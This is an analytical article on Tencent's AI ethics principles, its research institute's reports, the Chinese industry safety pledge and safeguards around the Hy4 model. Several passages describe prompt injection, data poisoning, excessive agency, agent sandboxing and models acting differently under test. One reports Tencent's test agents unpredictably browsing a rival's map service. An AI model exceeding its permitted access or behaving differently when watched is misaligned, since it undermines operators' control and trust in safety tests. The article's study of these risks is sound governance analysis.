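# Tencent's AI ethics and safety commitments

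## "Tech for Good" and Tencent's own AI principles

Tencent is a Chinese internet company best known for WeChat, an app for messaging, payments and everyday services. Founded in 1998 and listed in Hong Kong since 2004, it also publishes video games, sells cloud computing and builds large AI models called Hunyuan, or Hy. Since 2018 it has made public statements about how people should build and use AI. Some are its own principles, under the slogan "Tech for Good" (科技向善). Others come from its in-house research institute or from a pledge run by a Chinese industry alliance. Tencent must also obey China's rules on generative AI, and it helps write the technical standards behind them.

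Few companies can reach as many people with an AI product as Tencent. It reported 1.449 billion monthly accounts on WeChat and Weixin, the app's mainland version, in its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). It released its Hy4 model that November, and more than ten million people a day use WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office tasks. Tencent also offers consumers Yuanbao, a general assistant, and Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat. Xiaowei is still in limited testing but already has 30 million daily users, according to Tencent's public relations director in 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, wrote in the company's report on its social work, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*, that a badly aimed social project does limited damage, but an AI system on a large platform copies the same mistake quickly.

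### From a research project to a corporate mission

The slogan began as the name of a research project. Jason Si, a Tencent vice president, started the project, according to CUHK Law's short biography, *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Si heads the Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy and social research body. The institute's project page, *Tech for Good*, gives 2017 as the starting year and lists the aims as spreading the benefits of new technology to most people and designing products so that the technology is not misused. The project covered technology in general and consisted of surveys, case studies, an award and an annual forum.

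AI entered the "Tech for Good" discussion on 17 September 2018, when Ma Huateng (also known as Pony Ma), Tencent's chairman and chief executive, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He asked four questions, none of which contained a promise about Tencent's products, though later accounts credit him with proposing an ethical framework there. According to the transcript in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, he wanted AI practitioners around the world to think about whether algorithms can become transparent and explainable; how people can stop AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person must still answer for what an AI decides; whether as many people as possible can use AI; and whether it can repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe and stable. Zhang (2018), in *Business leaders have their say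 on AI*, a China Daily report, also described four questions to the industry.

Si turned the questions into requirements, translating Ma's four Chinese terms as available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. He pronounced the acronym, ARCC, as "ark", after Noah's ark. The Tencent Research Institute then explained what meeting each requirement involves.

"Available" means that AI should reach as many people as possible. The institute also includes fairness under this principle, saying that developers should use accurate, complete and representative data, and should find and remove bias while they build a system. It suggests audits, impact assessments and an ethics board as ways to do this. "Reliable" covers resistance to cyberattack, rigorous testing, privacy, and "political security", which the institute does not define.

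The institute's "comprehensible" principle calls for "explanation rather than technological transparency", so the amount of information can vary by audience and a company may take its intellectual property into account. Users should still learn a system's purpose, function, limits and impact, and should be able to challenge its decisions and obtain relief for harm. The "controllable" principle requires that humans keep effective control, that benefits substantially outweigh risks, and that someone defines where AI may be applied. The principle also covers any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which should serve the interests of humanity.

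The World Economic Forum essay *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* illustrates the framework with examples from Tencent's own business. For availability, it cites Miying, a system that screens medical images in hundreds of local hospitals. For reliability, it cites Tencent's self-driving cars, which covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company obtained a licence for public roads in Shenzhen.

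In March 2019, Ma, as a delegate to China's national legislature, also proposed official ethical guidelines for new technologies, safety standards for AI applications and industry bodies to carry out ethics reviews, 环球网 (2019) reported. Tencent's social responsibility report for 2018, *腾讯二十 向善而行* (2019), said the company was considering whether to write the slogan into its mission, which it did on 11 November 2019. The firmest commitment in the announcement, Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019), was that any game that failed to adopt the company's system for limiting children's play would cease operation. The announcement mentions AI only in a list of good uses, such as finding abducted children.

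On 19 April 2021 Tencent made "sustainable social value" part of the base of its corporate strategy, alongside its consumer and industrial internet businesses, according to its *责任升级 价值共生* (2021). It set up a Sustainable Social Value unit, which works on digital tools for charities, basic science, rural development and carbon neutrality. Much of this work uses AI, but the unit's job is to find social uses for technology, not to check whether Tencent's models are safe.

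Li and Zhang (2025), who studied the unit through documents and expert interviews in *Technology for Good?*, are more critical. They call Tencent an "institutional chameleon" that gained legitimacy by reorganising itself in response to tightening regulation. They grant that the work has brought some social benefits, but argue that it is also becoming a new line of business. The timing fits the first part of their argument. Ma repeated the slogan at the Shanghai conference in 2021 but avoided mentioning Beijing's crackdown on large technology companies (South China Morning Post, *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes ‘tech for good’ at Shanghai AI conference*). But Tencent had adopted the slogan two years earlier, so regulatory pressure in 2021 explains the new unit better than it explains the idea.

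### What an investor asked for

Shareholder pressure for something more specific came from EOS, the stewardship team of the asset manager Federated Hermes. EOS met Tencent in January 2019 and asked the company to cover AI ethics in its next ESG (environmental, social and governance) report. In May, eight months after Ma's speech, EOS recommended that Tencent adopt its own principles for the ethical use of AI, so it evidently did not think the speech had settled the matter.

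According to Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023), EOS asked Tencent in 2020 for regular reports on government and third-party requests that affect users' privacy. In 2022, EOS sent Tencent principles under which companies should disclose what they use algorithms for, explain how the algorithms work, and let users decide whether algorithms shape their experience.

Tencent met some of this. It published a report on explainable AI in 2021. In 2023 it introduced an AI Data Security Management Policy, which requires all its businesses to follow rules such as data minimisation (collecting no more data than a task needs). The policy takes the four ARCC principles as its guide, so Ma's four words did influence at least one internal rule. Tencent would not give an exhaustive list of its AI uses, which it thought burdensome, and as of December 2023 it had published no periodic reports on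 government data requests.

It is hard to say how much of this EOS caused. Tencent fact-checked the case study, and the outcomes Federated Hermes lists include some privacy changes Tencent made in 2018, before the two sides had met.

### The five Responsible AI Principles

Tencent introduced company-wide AI principles in April 2026, almost seven years after EOS recommended them. They appear in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* and, with the same wording, on its website. An outsider could check some of the five principles much more fully than others.

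The list opens with the belief that AI "should always serve humanity", in line with the Tech for Good mission. It is hard to think of evidence that would show Tencent had breached this.

Tencent also promises to keep refining its framework for governing AI risk, in areas including privacy, data security, algorithmic fairness and the prevention of misuse. All of these can be measured. For instance, an outsider could test a fairness claim if Tencent published which groups of users it compares and how large a gap it tolerates, but the AI pages of the ESG report include neither.

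The third principle bears most directly on safety. Tencent says it has a mechanism for identifying and responding to risks in research, deployment and operation, and that it sets "safety red lines". A red line is presumably something a model must never do, or a test result that would block its release. Tencent does not list any, so outsiders cannot tell whether a product has crossed one. It also promises to deal with emergencies "rapidly", but gives no time limits for AI. For ordinary cybersecurity, it requires its teams to contain an intrusion within 30 minutes and address critical vulnerabilities within two hours.

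Under the fourth principle, Tencent tells users about the limits of its AI through "clear explanations or identifiers". Users can check part of this themselves by opening Yuanbao to see whether it warns about errors, or by generating a picture and looking for a label. Tencent says it follows China's labelling rules by adding both explicit labels, which people can see, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data. Checking whether the stated limits are accurate is harder and requires independent testing.

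Finally, Tencent promises to work with others on technical standards and developer communities. Readers can verify that it has released Hy models for anyone to download, helped to draft two security testing standards for the World Digital Technology Academy, and signed the Chinese industry alliance's safety pledge. However, helping to draft a test falls short of publishing the company's own results on it.

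### Committees, reviews and a certificate

Tencent names an AI Technical Committee as the body responsible for AI inside the company. The committee sits under a group-level Technical Committee and carries out security assessments and governance of AI projects. It oversees working groups on AI evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms, among others. Its members are the technical leads from the various business groups, so the people who assess AI projects come from the divisions that build them. This gives them the knowledge to find problems, but they also have colleagues waiting to launch those projects.

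Tencent's board delegates ESG oversight to its Corporate Governance Committee, which meets twice a year with an ESG Working Group of executives and staff. The working group has five special committees, which cover privacy and data security, biodiversity, diversity, communication and supply chains. None is dedicated to AI, although "Responsible AI" is one of the 30 topics in the company's assessment of what matters to its business and stakeholders.

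Tencent now has AI in more than 700 product use cases, so routine checks matter. It describes a joint review before launch by its technical, security, operational and legal departments, followed by automated monitoring and manual sampling for accuracy, stability and fairness. It also runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These are sensible practices, but the AI pages don't include any results, such as how many products were reviewed, what the red teams found, or whether a review ever stopped a launch. An outside firm gave the ESG report limited assurance, which is a lighter check than a full audit.

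The strongest outside evidence is Tencent Cloud's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, describes the standard as a framework for organisations to govern the development and use of AI responsibly. Assessors therefore look at how an organisation runs its AI work. The certificate doesn't measure a model's quality, and a certified company can still release a bad model. Because the certificate belongs to Tencent Cloud and not the whole group, it is not by itself evidence about the AI inside WeChat or Tencent's games. Tencent lists the certificate among its progress in 2025, after the China Quality Certification Centre had certified its rival Alibaba Cloud in August 2024 (CQC, 2024).

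### "People-centred, AI for good"

In July 2026, Ma restated the company's mission for the AI era as "people-centred, AI for good" (以人为本，AI向善) in the opening letter of the 2025 social value report. Tencent had already used "AI for good" in the title of the previous year's report, *AI向善 生态共创*.

Ma gives the phrase three meanings. The first is wide access. He argues that a society in which a thousand people use AI will not innovate much, while a hundred million or a billion users will keep improving it by adapting it and giving feedback. The second is safety, which he calls "invisible infrastructure" and compares to the guardrails and signs on a road. The third is inclusion, by which he means starting with the needs of the elderly, the disabled and others whom technology tends to leave behind.

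Access and safety can conflict in Tencent's plans. Ma expects WeChat users to be able to raise their own AI agents with personality and memory, which would bring agents to more than a billion people with little effort. A longer trial would be safer but would delay the benefit. In his letter, Ma lists access, inclusion and safety together as the core of the mission, but he also calls safety the "precondition" and says that steadiness matters more than speed. Read strictly, the second passage means that safety takes priority over access. He does not say how much risk would be enough to hold a product back.

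This vagueness is the main objection to all of Tencent's language on AI, from ARCC onward. Almost any product can be said to serve humanity, so a promise to do so doesn't bind the company to anything. The Tencent Research Institute partly conceded this at the start, when it wrote that ethics is "just the beginning" of a spectrum of rules that extends to regulation, criminal law and international law. The essay for the World Economic Forum placed ARCC at the light end of that spectrum, alongside social conventions and self-regulation.

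Tencent replies to the doubters in the social value report by arguing that AI is not good by nature, so the developers who shape it carry the first responsibility. It says it has built the five principles into the underlying design of its technology, with law, public scrutiny and users supposed to supply the remaining checks. It also says it brings its models into line with ethical standards through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training that adjust a model's behaviour. Training principles into a model could well constrain it more than a slogan does. But an outsider would need to see the standards and the test results to know, and Tencent gives no example of a product that it changed or held back because of one of the five principles.

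## The Tencent Research Institute's reports on AI ethics and governance

The Tencent Research Institute studies law and policy, digital society and the industrial economy, and it has written about AI ethics since it worked out what each of the four ARCC principles would require. Its director, Jason Si, also publishes under his Chinese name, Si Xiao. He still held the post on 26 May 2026, when he gave a keynote at a conference on AI and work, according to HKU Faculty of Law's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026). Cao Jianfeng was a senior researcher at the institute when he wrote its review of AI ethics in January 2026. He may have left since, because a Fudan University report of July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, lists an adviser of the same name at Shenzhen University, though this could be someone else.

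The institute does research and makes proposals, but it doesn't approve models. Tencent's AI Technical Committee and the departments that review products before launch do that, so a warning in one of the institute's reports can delay a release only if one of those bodies acts on it.

Much of what the institute publishes about AI is news. In a January 2025 report on the previous year's AI keywords, the Tencent Research Institute (2025) described its daily digest of ten developments, weekly index of 50 keywords and series of short videos. It had compiled a database of more than 300,000 Chinese characters from this work, and chose 50 keywords to sum up the year. Safety is not among the eight fields the keywords cover, which are image processing, video generation, 3D generation, coding assistants, agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), AI that runs on personal devices, robotics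 and foundation models.

### What "value-aligned" meant in 2020

Tencent Research Institute's slide presentation *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020) used the term "value-aligned" more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The presentation followed the institute's 2019 work on technology ethics and trust, and it describes ethics as a way of "rebuilding trust in digital society". Trust in the technology itself was to come from ARCC and several levels of governance. The institute also wanted AI to support people's wellbeing and a sustainable society. It thought AI could not yet solve difficult, complex problems.

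The institute proposed "ethics by design" as its route to value-aligned AI. It wanted engineers to build fairness, digital wellbeing and users' right to information into products from the start, as the older idea of privacy by design does for privacy protection. Its one technical example was federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

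AI researchers now usually use "value alignment" in a different sense, to mean making a model's behaviour match human intentions and values. Federated learning could keep patients' records inside their hospitals, but the resulting model might still give dangerous medical advice. Developers of large language models commonly work on alignment through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second model rates highly. The method depends on these people's preferences, so the model learns to give wrong answers confidently if people prefer such answers to hesitant correct ones.

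### The 2024 report on large-model safety

The institute turned to large models in 2023 with a report on ten trends, which it published jointly with Tongji University and Tencent Cloud. Si wrote in the preface that AI's progress in creative work was causing concern and that people should rethink its impact (Wang, 2023, *Tencent report discusses impact of AI*). In the same article, a Tencent Cloud vice president said the company had announced its own large-model product in June.

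The *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* followed in January 2024. The institute wrote it with a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University laboratory, Tencent's Hunyuan team and its Zhuque Lab, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). Zhuque Lab, set up in 2019 within the company's security department, studies attacks on AI models and agents and has released a free tool for red-teaming them. The report therefore drew on practical experience of building and attacking Tencent's models, but the Hunyuan team was also writing about the safety of the kind of product it makes.

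The Chinese word in the title, 安全, means both "safety" and "security", and the report covers both. According to Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, its discussion of security emphasizes protecting a model's source code, its development cycle and developers' working environment. An attacker with access to these could steal the model or tamper with it before it reached users.

The report also highlights a list of ten vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The edition current at the time included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, poisoned training data, leaks of sensitive information and theft of the model. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers systems with more permissions or independence than their task needs. For example, an email assistant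 that only has to summarise messages shouldn't be able to delete them. Excessive agency is a limited form of losing control of AI, and it matters more as companies release agents.

Jeffrey Ding's *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics* indicates that value alignment is the report's other main subject. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI. Security measures alone can't solve the alignment problem, because a model that nobody has attacked or stolen can still deceive users or help them do harm.

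### From selling point to open question

Six months later, Tencent Research Institute's *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024) listed alignment as the last of its ten trends, describing it as an important competitive strength for large-model products and as relevant to the future of artificial general intelligence.

Businesses won't put a model in front of their customers if it insults them or invents refunds, so a developer that prevents such behaviour should sell more. But the market rewards only the safety that buyers can notice. A customer comparing two office assistants would probably not find out that one could help an expert make a weapon, or that it behaved differently when it detected a test, so competition gives developers much less reason to spend money on those problems.

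By January 2026 the institute was writing less confidently about alignment. In *2026大模型伦理深度观察*, a review of the previous year, Cao (2026) observed that the best systems were approaching doctoral level in programming and scientific reasoning, while people's understanding of how they work was falling further behind. He described generative AI as something developers "cultivate" more than they "build", since its inner workings emerge during training and nobody designs them directly.

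Cao drew four questions from this: how people can see how an AI system reaches its decisions, how they can keep its behaviour consistent with human values, how developers can release frontier models safely and responsibly, and what people should do if AI systems might deserve moral consideration. In his view, AI governance is moving from controlling what AI does to understanding how it thinks and whether it is sincere.

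The question of sincerity, which the 2020 slides did not raise, makes the older remedies look weaker. ARCC relies on testing, but if a model can recognise a test and act accordingly, good results are poor evidence of how it will behave with users. Interpretability research might help, because it tries to read a model's internal processes directly. In 2020 the institute wanted developers to solve the "black box" problem mainly so that users could receive explanations, but in Cao's view developers need those explanations too.

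His last question, about AI consciousness and welfare, is further from anything in ARCC, which treats AI throughout as a tool for human benefit.

### Have the reports changed anything?

Within Tencent, the institute's influence is clearest in the 2023 AI Data Security Management Policy, which uses ARCC as its guide. The institute's work is less closely connected to the five Responsible AI Principles of 2026. The institute and the company both want AI to serve humanity and users to know its limits, but such aims are common in corporate AI principles. The institute had also wanted people to be able to challenge an AI decision and obtain relief for harm, whereas Tencent's principle on the limits of AI provides for an explanation or a label.

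Evidence of influence on Chinese policy is even weaker. One possible case is a report on AI safety governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the industry ministry. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding notes that CAICT cites the same OWASP list as the Tencent report. CAICT also names "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving models.

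However, the OWASP list is public and well known among security specialists, so both institutes could easily have found it independently. Ding mentions it as an example of how knowledge spreads, along with CAICT's use of a paper from a German cybersecurity centre. CAICT (2026) says in the preface that its report builds on its own earlier publications, beginning with a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, which came out more than two years before the Tencent report. The resemblance between the two reports is not evidence that CAICT took its ideas from Tencent.

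### Whose interests the institute serves

A company's research institute has a reason to prefer rules that suit its owner. In a *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* paper on AI "ethics washing" in general, Yang Jin and Du Yanyong distinguish hypocritical motives from false results. Outsiders can't observe the Tencent Research Institute's motives, but they can read its publications.

The Tencent Research Institute's position on transparency is the best evidence for the objection. Its first explanation of ARCC called for algorithmic transparency and audits under the "comprehensible" principle. The 2020 slides omit that call, although they list audits elsewhere as a possible tool against bias. Intellectual property was already a reason for limiting disclosure, and the slides add data privacy and the safety of AI applications. According to the slides, developers should explain decisions "where appropriate",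 without giving the complete algorithm or every step.

Some of this is reasonable. Someone refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against them, and a page of code wouldn't help. Full disclosure could also make a system easier to attack. But the institute doesn't say who judges when an explanation is appropriate, which in practice leaves the decision to the company. Intellectual property is also a poor reason for weakening the call for audits, because an independent auditor with confidential access could protect both trade secrets and the public.

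The institute's work also overlaps with Tencent's marketing. In *大模型发展趋势及腾讯公司自主创新实践*, an article published under the institute's name in the *Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences*, Si (2024) wrote that Tencent had made breakthroughs in large models and that Hunyuan performed excellently on tasks combining text with other media. Five of the six people listed first in the credits of the 2024 trends report held posts at Tencent, three of them in its cloud business. One of the report's ten trends was that games would become the best training ground for AI agents, a prediction that suits Tencent's interests as one of the world's largest games companies. The institute has also published reports on AI in advertising, which Tencent sells, and, with the accounting firm KPMG, on large models in finance, where Tencent supplies cloud services to banks.

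None of this makes the institute's claims false, and some passages conflict with Tencent's interests. The institute's spectrum of rules for AI extends to criminal law, so it isn't asking the state to leave the industry alone. Cao also admits that developers don't understand the inner workings of their models, which is awkward for a company that has put AI into hundreds of product use cases.

But these passages, as written, require little of Tencent. The institute's explanation of ARCC doesn't specify what conduct should be a crime, which audits should be compulsory or who should pay when AI harms someone. Cao asks how to keep releasing frontier models responsibly, which assumes that Tencent and its rivals will continue to release them.

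## The AI Industry Alliance's safety pledge and what Tencent has done under it

In December 2024 Tencent joined competitors in signing the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). The alliance's members include companies and universities, but CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, led its founding in October 2017 and serves as its secretariat. By mid-2019 AIIA had more than 250 ordinary members, and Tencent was one of 29 vice-chairs of its council, along with Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to New America's *Translation* (2019).

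On 31 May 2019 the alliance published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry and invited comments. Like Tencent's ARCC principles, it called for AI that people can control and understand, but it was stricter about transparency. Developers would have to be able to describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decisions, whereas the Tencent Research Institute preferred explanations. Signatories would also "strive to break data islands and platform monopolies", which could conflict with Tencent's interests as the owner of WeChat. Tencent's seat on the council doesn't show that it helped to write the draft or agreed with it.

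AIIA's voluntary documents can shape later regulation. Singer writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations, including the joint pledge, became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He also thinks the industry ministry's backing gives the 2024 pledge more weight than a purely private promise would have.

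### The six commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 first signatories, including Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI. Each company promised to:

1. appoint a leader and a specialist team for AI safety, set "realistic" risk baselines, manage risks throughout development and deployment, and take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases models openly;
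2. red-team its models before each release or update, and test large models for safety and reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law;
3. detect and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it;
4. monitor the hardware and software its AI runs on, carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and prepare for security incidents;
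5. disclose its safety measures, along with its models' abilities, limits and potential risks;
6. research risks at the frontier, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share the findings.

A company could prove much of this with records, such as the date and results of a red-team test. Terms like "realistic" and "appropriate" are harder to verify because each company decides what the words mean. The signatories also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the pledge has no auditor, deadline or penalty.

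### How the pledge differs from Seoul's

Seven months earlier, 16 companies had made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only developer from mainland China among them. Tencent did not sign, although its models were already strong. That November, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote that Hunyuan was "by some measures" world class. Singer says the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but doesn't name them. He believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese pledge, since both cover red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, sometimes in identical language.

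The two pledges differ most when a test goes badly, such as when a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen more dangerous. Under the terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a Seoul signatory should already have published the point at which such a risk becomes "intolerable". It has promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risk below that point.

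AIIA signatories have promised to test their models, set a baseline for risk and inform the public of potential dangers. They can set the baseline wherever they like, and they have not promised to withhold a model. Seoul signatories also choose their own thresholds, though with advice from "trusted actors" such as their governments. But they have to publish the thresholds and say how they will avoid crossing them, so outsiders can notice if a company later changes one.

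Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy. He also notes that the Chinese pledge is more thorough on data and infrastructure security and specifically covers open-source releases. The open-source clause matters for Tencent because it cannot recall a model once developers have downloaded it.

Signing the Seoul Commitments would not have guaranteed better conduct. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest called compliance with the commitments "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

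### What the companies disclosed

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the Chinese pledge, according to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance. The practices covered areas including safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. By the time of the report, 22 companies had signed the pledge.

The 18 companies disclosed an average of about 2.4 practices each, compared with six commitments. CAICT calls these typical practices, so a company that disclosed nothing about data poisoning, for example, may still check for it. The report doesn't name the companies but refers readers to a disclosure website, so its totals alone don't show whether Tencent was one of them.

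The totals also don't show that the disclosures were accurate. CAICT suggests that future testing, including work with third parties, could ensure that companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. However, CAICT would not be a wholly detached examiner. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance, support or assistance with the same report.

### The revised framework of July 2025

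Also in July 2025, CAICT and several partners presented a seven-point version of the pledge at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They presented it on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, took part in the launch.

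CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) repeats most of the text of the 2024 pledge. It adds a seventh point on international cooperation, public education and skills training. The more important change is to the sixth point, on frontier research, which now includes preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" but no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

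Using a model to plan an attack is misuse, while an agent that exceeds its instructions can do harm without any malicious user. The revised framework still calls for risk management throughout a system's life, which could cover such agents, but companies no longer specifically promise to study them.

Elmgren and colleagues describe the framework as a "second round of commitments" and say that DeepSeek and some other key companies were "conspicuously absent". A reader commented under their article that this was misleading because AIIA had only set out its future work, so the companies had nothing to sign yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge.

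CnAISDA's members issued the framework, and CAICT planned to put it into practice afterwards with "signatory companies" through disclosure and testing. The framework is more than a work plan, though, because it is written as a code of conduct in the same first-person form as the pledge that companies signed in 2024. A company's absence from the framework is weak evidence that it rejected the additions and no evidence that it accepted them. Tencent signed the 2024 text, so its known promise covers uncontrollable agents but doesn't specifically mention misuse in high-risk fields.

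### Tencent's security work

Tencent's best-documented work under the pledge is on infrastructure. Its Zhuque Lab built AI-Infra-Guard, which can check 30 AI components for vulnerabilities, according to CAICT. Elsewhere in its report, CAICT describes one such vulnerability in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers. By default, Ollama opened a network port without checking who was connecting, so an attacker who reached the port could steal data or feed in false information.

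Tencent also uses an inventory of AI components, known as an AI-SBOM, to monitor newly reported vulnerabilities. Outsiders can judge AI-Infra-Guard for themselves because it is free, but they can't tell from it how often Tencent scans its own systems or how quickly it repairs them.

The commitment on management is harder to assess. CAICT confirms that Tencent has an organisation for AI safety governance, but gives no detail. Tencent's Responsible AI Principles mention "safety red lines" without listing them. Tencent may well have set the baselines it promised and failed only to disclose them.

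Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice president, described the company's safeguards at a government-backed cybersecurity forum in Jinan on 15 September 2026. During training, Tencent separates its computing resources into isolated zones to keep data and model files from leaking. When a model is running, Tencent uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that shields users' data from theft and tampering. A firewall inspects the model's inputs and outputs for attacks such as prompt injection.

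These measures fit the promises on access and privacy well. They protect less against poisoned training data, because a false or malicious document can enter an isolated zone along with the rest of the dataset. Zhu did not address that problem or give figures for how many attacks the safeguards stop. He was also partly presenting Tencent's security products for businesses and individuals.

### Keeping agents under control

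Zhu also described three layers of protection for agents. The first is a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can do and blocks abnormal actions as they happen. The second requires separate authorisation for each tool an agent uses and records the agent's actions. The third covers "skills", which are add-ons from other companies that give agents new abilities. Tencent checks the risks of these skills together with their suppliers.

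An incident made public the following month suggests that Tencent had not applied such limits everywhere. Tencent reported that agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unpredictably. While browsing the web, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had searched for information on Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. Tencent said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that an internal review had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised to control agents' internet access more tightly and monitor them more closely.

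Reporting the incident was consistent with the pledge's commitment to transparency, but the explanation is only partly reassuring. An agent can cause trouble without deliberately targeting a competitor, and the company operating it is responsible for its internet access whichever model it runs on. Zhu may have been describing Tencent's commercial products and not its internal test systems, but test systems also need limits because developers should expect them to behave in unexpected ways.

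### Hy4's missing hacking lessons

Tencent's most specific safety measure was to filter the training data for Hy4, launched on 4 November 2026. The company removed material on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). It trained the model instead on defensive work, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had limited its newest model's offensive abilities the month before.

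Filtering training data suits a model that anyone can download. Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who downloads the model can train the refusals away. It is harder to add knowledge that the model never learned.

An attacker could still use fine-tuning to teach Hy4 some of the missing material. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the licence allows modification and that Tencent supplies resources for fine-tuning. Defensive skills also have offensive uses, because someone who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of repairing it. Tests of the released version alone would therefore underestimate the risk.

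Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 before the launch. Tencent said they found no sign of a heightened risk that people could use the model to hack software. It also said Hy4 could not substantially simplify harmful biological experiments, and put the model's biological capabilities well below "high-risk thresholds", according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026).

This is closer to Seoul's approach than anything in the AIIA pledge, since it implies that Tencent measures its models against a threshold. To match the Seoul promise, Tencent would also need to publish the threshold in advance and commit to withholding any model that crossed it. The reassurance may not last long. Around the time of the launch, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that AI would soon reach a critical point in biology, bringing risks of bioweapons and new pandemics.

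When it launched Hy4, Tencent promised to publish the model's weights and system cards (documents describing its safety evaluations) "in the coming days". It released the weights and a safety evaluation card on 20 November, so it appears to have kept its promise, but people had already been able to use Hy4 for 16 days. The pledge sets no deadline for such documents, but publishing them on launch day would be more useful to customers deciding whether to adopt the model.

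Tencent had already made Hy4 preview available for download on 28 August, before the November precautions, according to Tencent (2026). The preview is the same size as the final model, with 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Tencent's statements about filtering concern the November model, so they don't establish how it trained the preview.

Hy4's launch announcement is also relevant to the pledge's promise to research "uncontrollable elements". Tencent said the model was entering the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", meaning that AI helps to develop better AI. So far this has included using Hy4 to optimise the systems that train smaller models with the same architecture. This is far from a model redesigning itself without human help, but it could make development faster and harder for people to follow. Tencent presented this work as an advance in scientific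 research, while its account of safeguards emphasised cybersecurity and biology.

### Who else has tested the models?

Tencent involved outsiders in one evaluation of Hy4. It asked 213 financial professionals, 153 of them from other institutions, to judge models' work on 579 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. Hy4 scored 3.04, narrowly ahead of a DeepSeek model at 2.97. The evaluation is relevant to the pledge, which lists finance as a field for reliability testing. But Tencent's own teams ran the study, and it measured how well the models did the tasks, not whether they could help someone commit fraud.

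In Tencent's internal tests, Hy4 also made things up less often than the preview, a worthwhile improvement from 12.95% to 7.2% on the same test. CAICT found rates above 10% in the language models it tested, but its results can't be compared with Tencent's because the rate depends heavily on the questions.

Outside researchers can download Hy4 and test it for dangerous abilities without Tencent's permission. Such work has a precedent in China, where Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published an analysis of frontier risks in a range of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025, as Elmgren and colleagues report. AIIA also has a safety benchmark, developed with more than 30 organisations. CAICT's January 2026 report describes the benchmark but doesn't give scores for individual companies. Publishing each signatory's results would let readers compare them with what the company has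 disclosed.

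## China's generative AI rules and Tencent's part in national standards

Tencent chose to sign the AI Safety Commitments, but it has to obey China's rules on generative AI. The main ones are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They would not cover a model that Tencent used only for internal research. Once the model powers a public product such as Yuanbao, the measures also apply to its training data.

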